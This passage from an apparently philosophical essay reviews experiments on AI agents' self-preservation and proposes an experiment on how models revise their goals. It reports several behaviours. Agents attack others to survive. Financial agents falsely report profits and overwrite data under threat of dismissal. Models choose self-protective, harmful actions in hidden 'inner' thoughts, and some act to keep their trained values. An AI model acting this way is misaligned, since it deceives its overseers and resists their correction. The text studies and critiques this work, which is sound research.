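It also seems unlikely that the agents were effectively revising their values to raise their scores, because the openness agents would have scored higher if they hadn't changed theirs. They couldn't have known this, since each agent saw only its own run.

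These agents got their values from a text file and had permission to change them. In other experiments, some models acted to keep their trained values when they learned they were about to lose them, as the argument for goal preservation predicts.

### Agents that could starve

Survival is easier to test than honesty or curiosity because researchers can threaten it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models by having them choose the actions of agents in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses one unit of energy when it stays still and two when it moves, and it dies when its energy runs out. It can collect energy, give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

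GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to when energy was plentiful. This fits a desire for fitness better than a desire for survival, since an agent that cared only about surviving would do better keeping the 150 units of energy that reproduction requires. But the rules listed reproduction among a few possible actions, so an agent with neither desire might have tried it anyway.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy available. Killing the other agent could roughly double the time an agent had left. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows how often the agents attacked.

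| Model | Original prompt | With the sentence about a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83% of its trials under the original prompt. The paper describes larger models as more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it counts among the larger ones, never attacked either.

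Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly stopped attacking when told it was playing a game. But the model's own existence wasn't at stake under either prompt, since the simulation only removes a character when an agent runs out of energy, and the model keeps running. GPT-4o may have been writing what a starving character would do under one prompt and what a player in a game would do under the other. One agent said "No hard feelings" when it attacked, which sounds like film dialogue and fits this second interpretation better.

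The experiment also seems to have used only six trials for each model and prompt, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When they had to cross poison to reach the treasure, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only 33% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time.

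Even an agent that wanted only the treasure might have turned back, because the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon", and it might have expected to die before reaching the treasure. Turning back therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent put survival before the task. A better test would tell the agent that it would certainly reach the treasure and would die immediately afterwards. An agent that valued survival only as a means to the treasure would then cross the poison.

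The three models that always crossed are evidence against the view that survival is every agent's ultimate goal, if their agents had goals at all. The agents may simply have been following the instruction.

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This seems plausible and would also explain why some agents shared their energy, since people write about generosity too. A model could then act as though it wanted to survive even if Heylighen is right that today's AI has no drive of its own to do so.

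### Choices under threat of shutdown

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested models in more ordinary jobs. In one experiment, a model managed a company's financial records and reported its results to the board each year. The prompt said that the company would dismiss the model after consecutive losses, and indicated that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three. They tested four models, five times each.

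All the reports were accurate in the profitable years. In the last year of losses, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of their five runs, and Qwen3 did so in two. The models also often overwrote the original data.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews other experiments and argues, in line with instrumental convergence, that such behaviour is a side effect of pursuing a task and doesn't require a desire to survive. This explanation doesn't fit the financial agent very well, because its task was to report the company's results, and lying about them would hardly help it do that. It might still have taken its real task to be keeping the board happy.

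Chin also reports a suggestion from researchers at Palisade Research that training in mathematics and coding may teach a model to get around obstacles, because it often rewards the model mainly for reaching the right final answer. The agent might then have treated the company's losses as another obstacle. Or it might have been imitating people, since there is plenty of writing about managers who hide losses to keep their jobs.

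We can't be sure that the threat of dismissal mattered. The prompt included the threat from the beginning, so comparing good years with bad ones doesn't separate its effect from the effect of having bad news to report. That would require comparing loss-making years with and without the threat.

Lu and colleagues also built a test of 1,000 short cases from combinations of 20 fields of work, 10 roles and 5 kinds of crisis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the cases and people checked them. In each case, the model can make a safe choice that may lead to its shutdown or a risky one that protects it but may harm others or break the law. The researchers asked 20 models to give two thoughts about each case, a "superficial" one that users would see and an "inner" one that nobody else would, and to make a choice in each.

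| Model | Risky in "superficial" thought | Risky in "inner" thought | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The "inner" thoughts may not show models' real preferences, because the prompt practically invites a contrast with what is said aloud. In a story, there would be little point in revealing a character's secret thoughts if they matched the character's words, so a model might invent selfish ones to suit the request. If the inner thoughts did show real preferences, GPT-5-Chat would be hiding a very strong preference for survival. It would also be hard to explain why the Qwen3 model in the last row is riskier in public than in private.

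Lu and colleagues' own follow-up supports this doubt. When they asked three small models for a single choice instead of two thoughts, the models took far fewer risks. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had made the risky choice in 46% of its "inner" thoughts and 16% of its "superficial" ones, but in only 4% of cases when it had to give one answer. Lu and colleagues accept that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts, and they don't claim to have found one.

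Adding a passage to the prompt about the importance of completing the mission raised the rate of risky choices from 8% to 46% for Qwen3-8B, from 4% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6% to 14% for a small DeepSeek model. Passages about the model's value to society or about long-term benefits had smaller effects.

The models took more risks to stay running when the task seemed more important, which is some evidence that they treated survival as a means to completing the task. But the passage that emphasised the task also included a warning that after a shutdown the model would become "an inactive, useless entity", so either the task's importance or the warning could have caused the increase.

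Lu and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in the three small models that is associated with self-preservation and was stronger when a model made the risky choice. Strengthening the pattern artificially led to more risky choices, and weakening it led to fewer. This is better evidence than anything a model writes about itself, because it shows that something inside the network affects the choice. But the same pattern might be active when a model writes a story about a shipwrecked sailor, so these results don't show that the model wants to survive.

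Researchers could separate these explanations by changing who is at risk and what would be lost in a shutdown. They could offer the model a replacement that would certainly do its job better. If the model wanted to survive only to do the job, it should accept being shut down. They could also ask it to choose on behalf of a human clerk who is about to be fired. If it was imitating what people write, it should take about the same risks for the clerk as for itself. If survival was a final end for the model, it should resist the replacement and take more risks for itself than for the clerk.

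### An experiment on changing a final end

None of these researchers gave a model a good reason to abandon an end and then measured whether it still pursued that end. An experiment could do this, but it would have to distinguish a change caused by reasoning from other changes, since a model's ends might also drift as it produces more text, or it might go along with whatever its prompt seems to ask for.

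Suppose researchers use training, rather than a prompt, to give a model the goal of making libraries as large as possible, so that editing the instructions doesn't remove the goal. To check that the goal is a final end, they tell the model that nobody will ever read the additional books and that the larger collection will achieve nothing else, then see whether it still pays for them.

Next, they make several hundred identical copies of the model and give each copy one of four texts of the same length:

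- A good argument that large collections aren't worth wanting. One of its premises is that great libraries have nearly always grown by emptying smaller ones.
- A bad argument for the same conclusion, in an equally confident tone. Its main premise is that libraries are usually made of stone.
- An invitation to reflect on its values, with no argument.
- An instruction to stop wanting large libraries.

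Afterwards, the researchers tell every copy that the claim about emptying smaller libraries is false. The three kinds of change should produce different results.

| What the copy reads | If it revises ends by reasoning | If its ends drift | If it goes along with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument | Large change | Some change | Large change |
| Bad argument | Little change | Some change | Large change |
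| Invitation to reflect | Little change, unless it finds an argument itself | Some change | Little change |
| Instruction to stop | Little change | Some change | Large change |
| News that the claim is false | The end returns, but only after the good argument | No effect | Much the same effect after either argument |

The last row matters most. A copy that gave up its end because of a premise should reconsider when the premise turns out to be false, as Nadia would have had to reconsider her choice of a quartet if she had been wrong about how much it would tour. A copy that had merely drifted would have no reason to reconsider.

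The researchers should measure what the copies do rather than what they say they value. For example, they could, without mentioning values, ask each copy to plan a town's budget. They should also offer each copy a large library that nobody had to give up any books for. A copy that gladly accepts it may still want large libraries and have only decided that they usually take too much from other people, which would be a trade-off between ends rather than a change in one.

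Making the change last would be harder. Conversation alone doesn't alter a model's trained network, so the old end would normally return in a new conversation. The researchers could train each copy further on its own answers and then test it without the original text. This training would also preserve the effects of drift and obedience, so they would have to train every group this way.

Six trials per group would be far too few. The researchers would need about 90 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 30% in how often the copies choose the larger library.

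If the good argument worked, a Humean could say that the model had already cared about small libraries and had only learned that its other end was bad for them. This reply is very hard to test in people, because nobody can remove the suspected deeper end and repeat the argument. With models, researchers could try to train a second set of copies to want large libraries but not care about small ones, and then give them the same argument. If it had no effect, that would support the Humean. If it worked just as well, the Humean would have to find some other end that the argument appealed to, and the researchers could try removing that one too.
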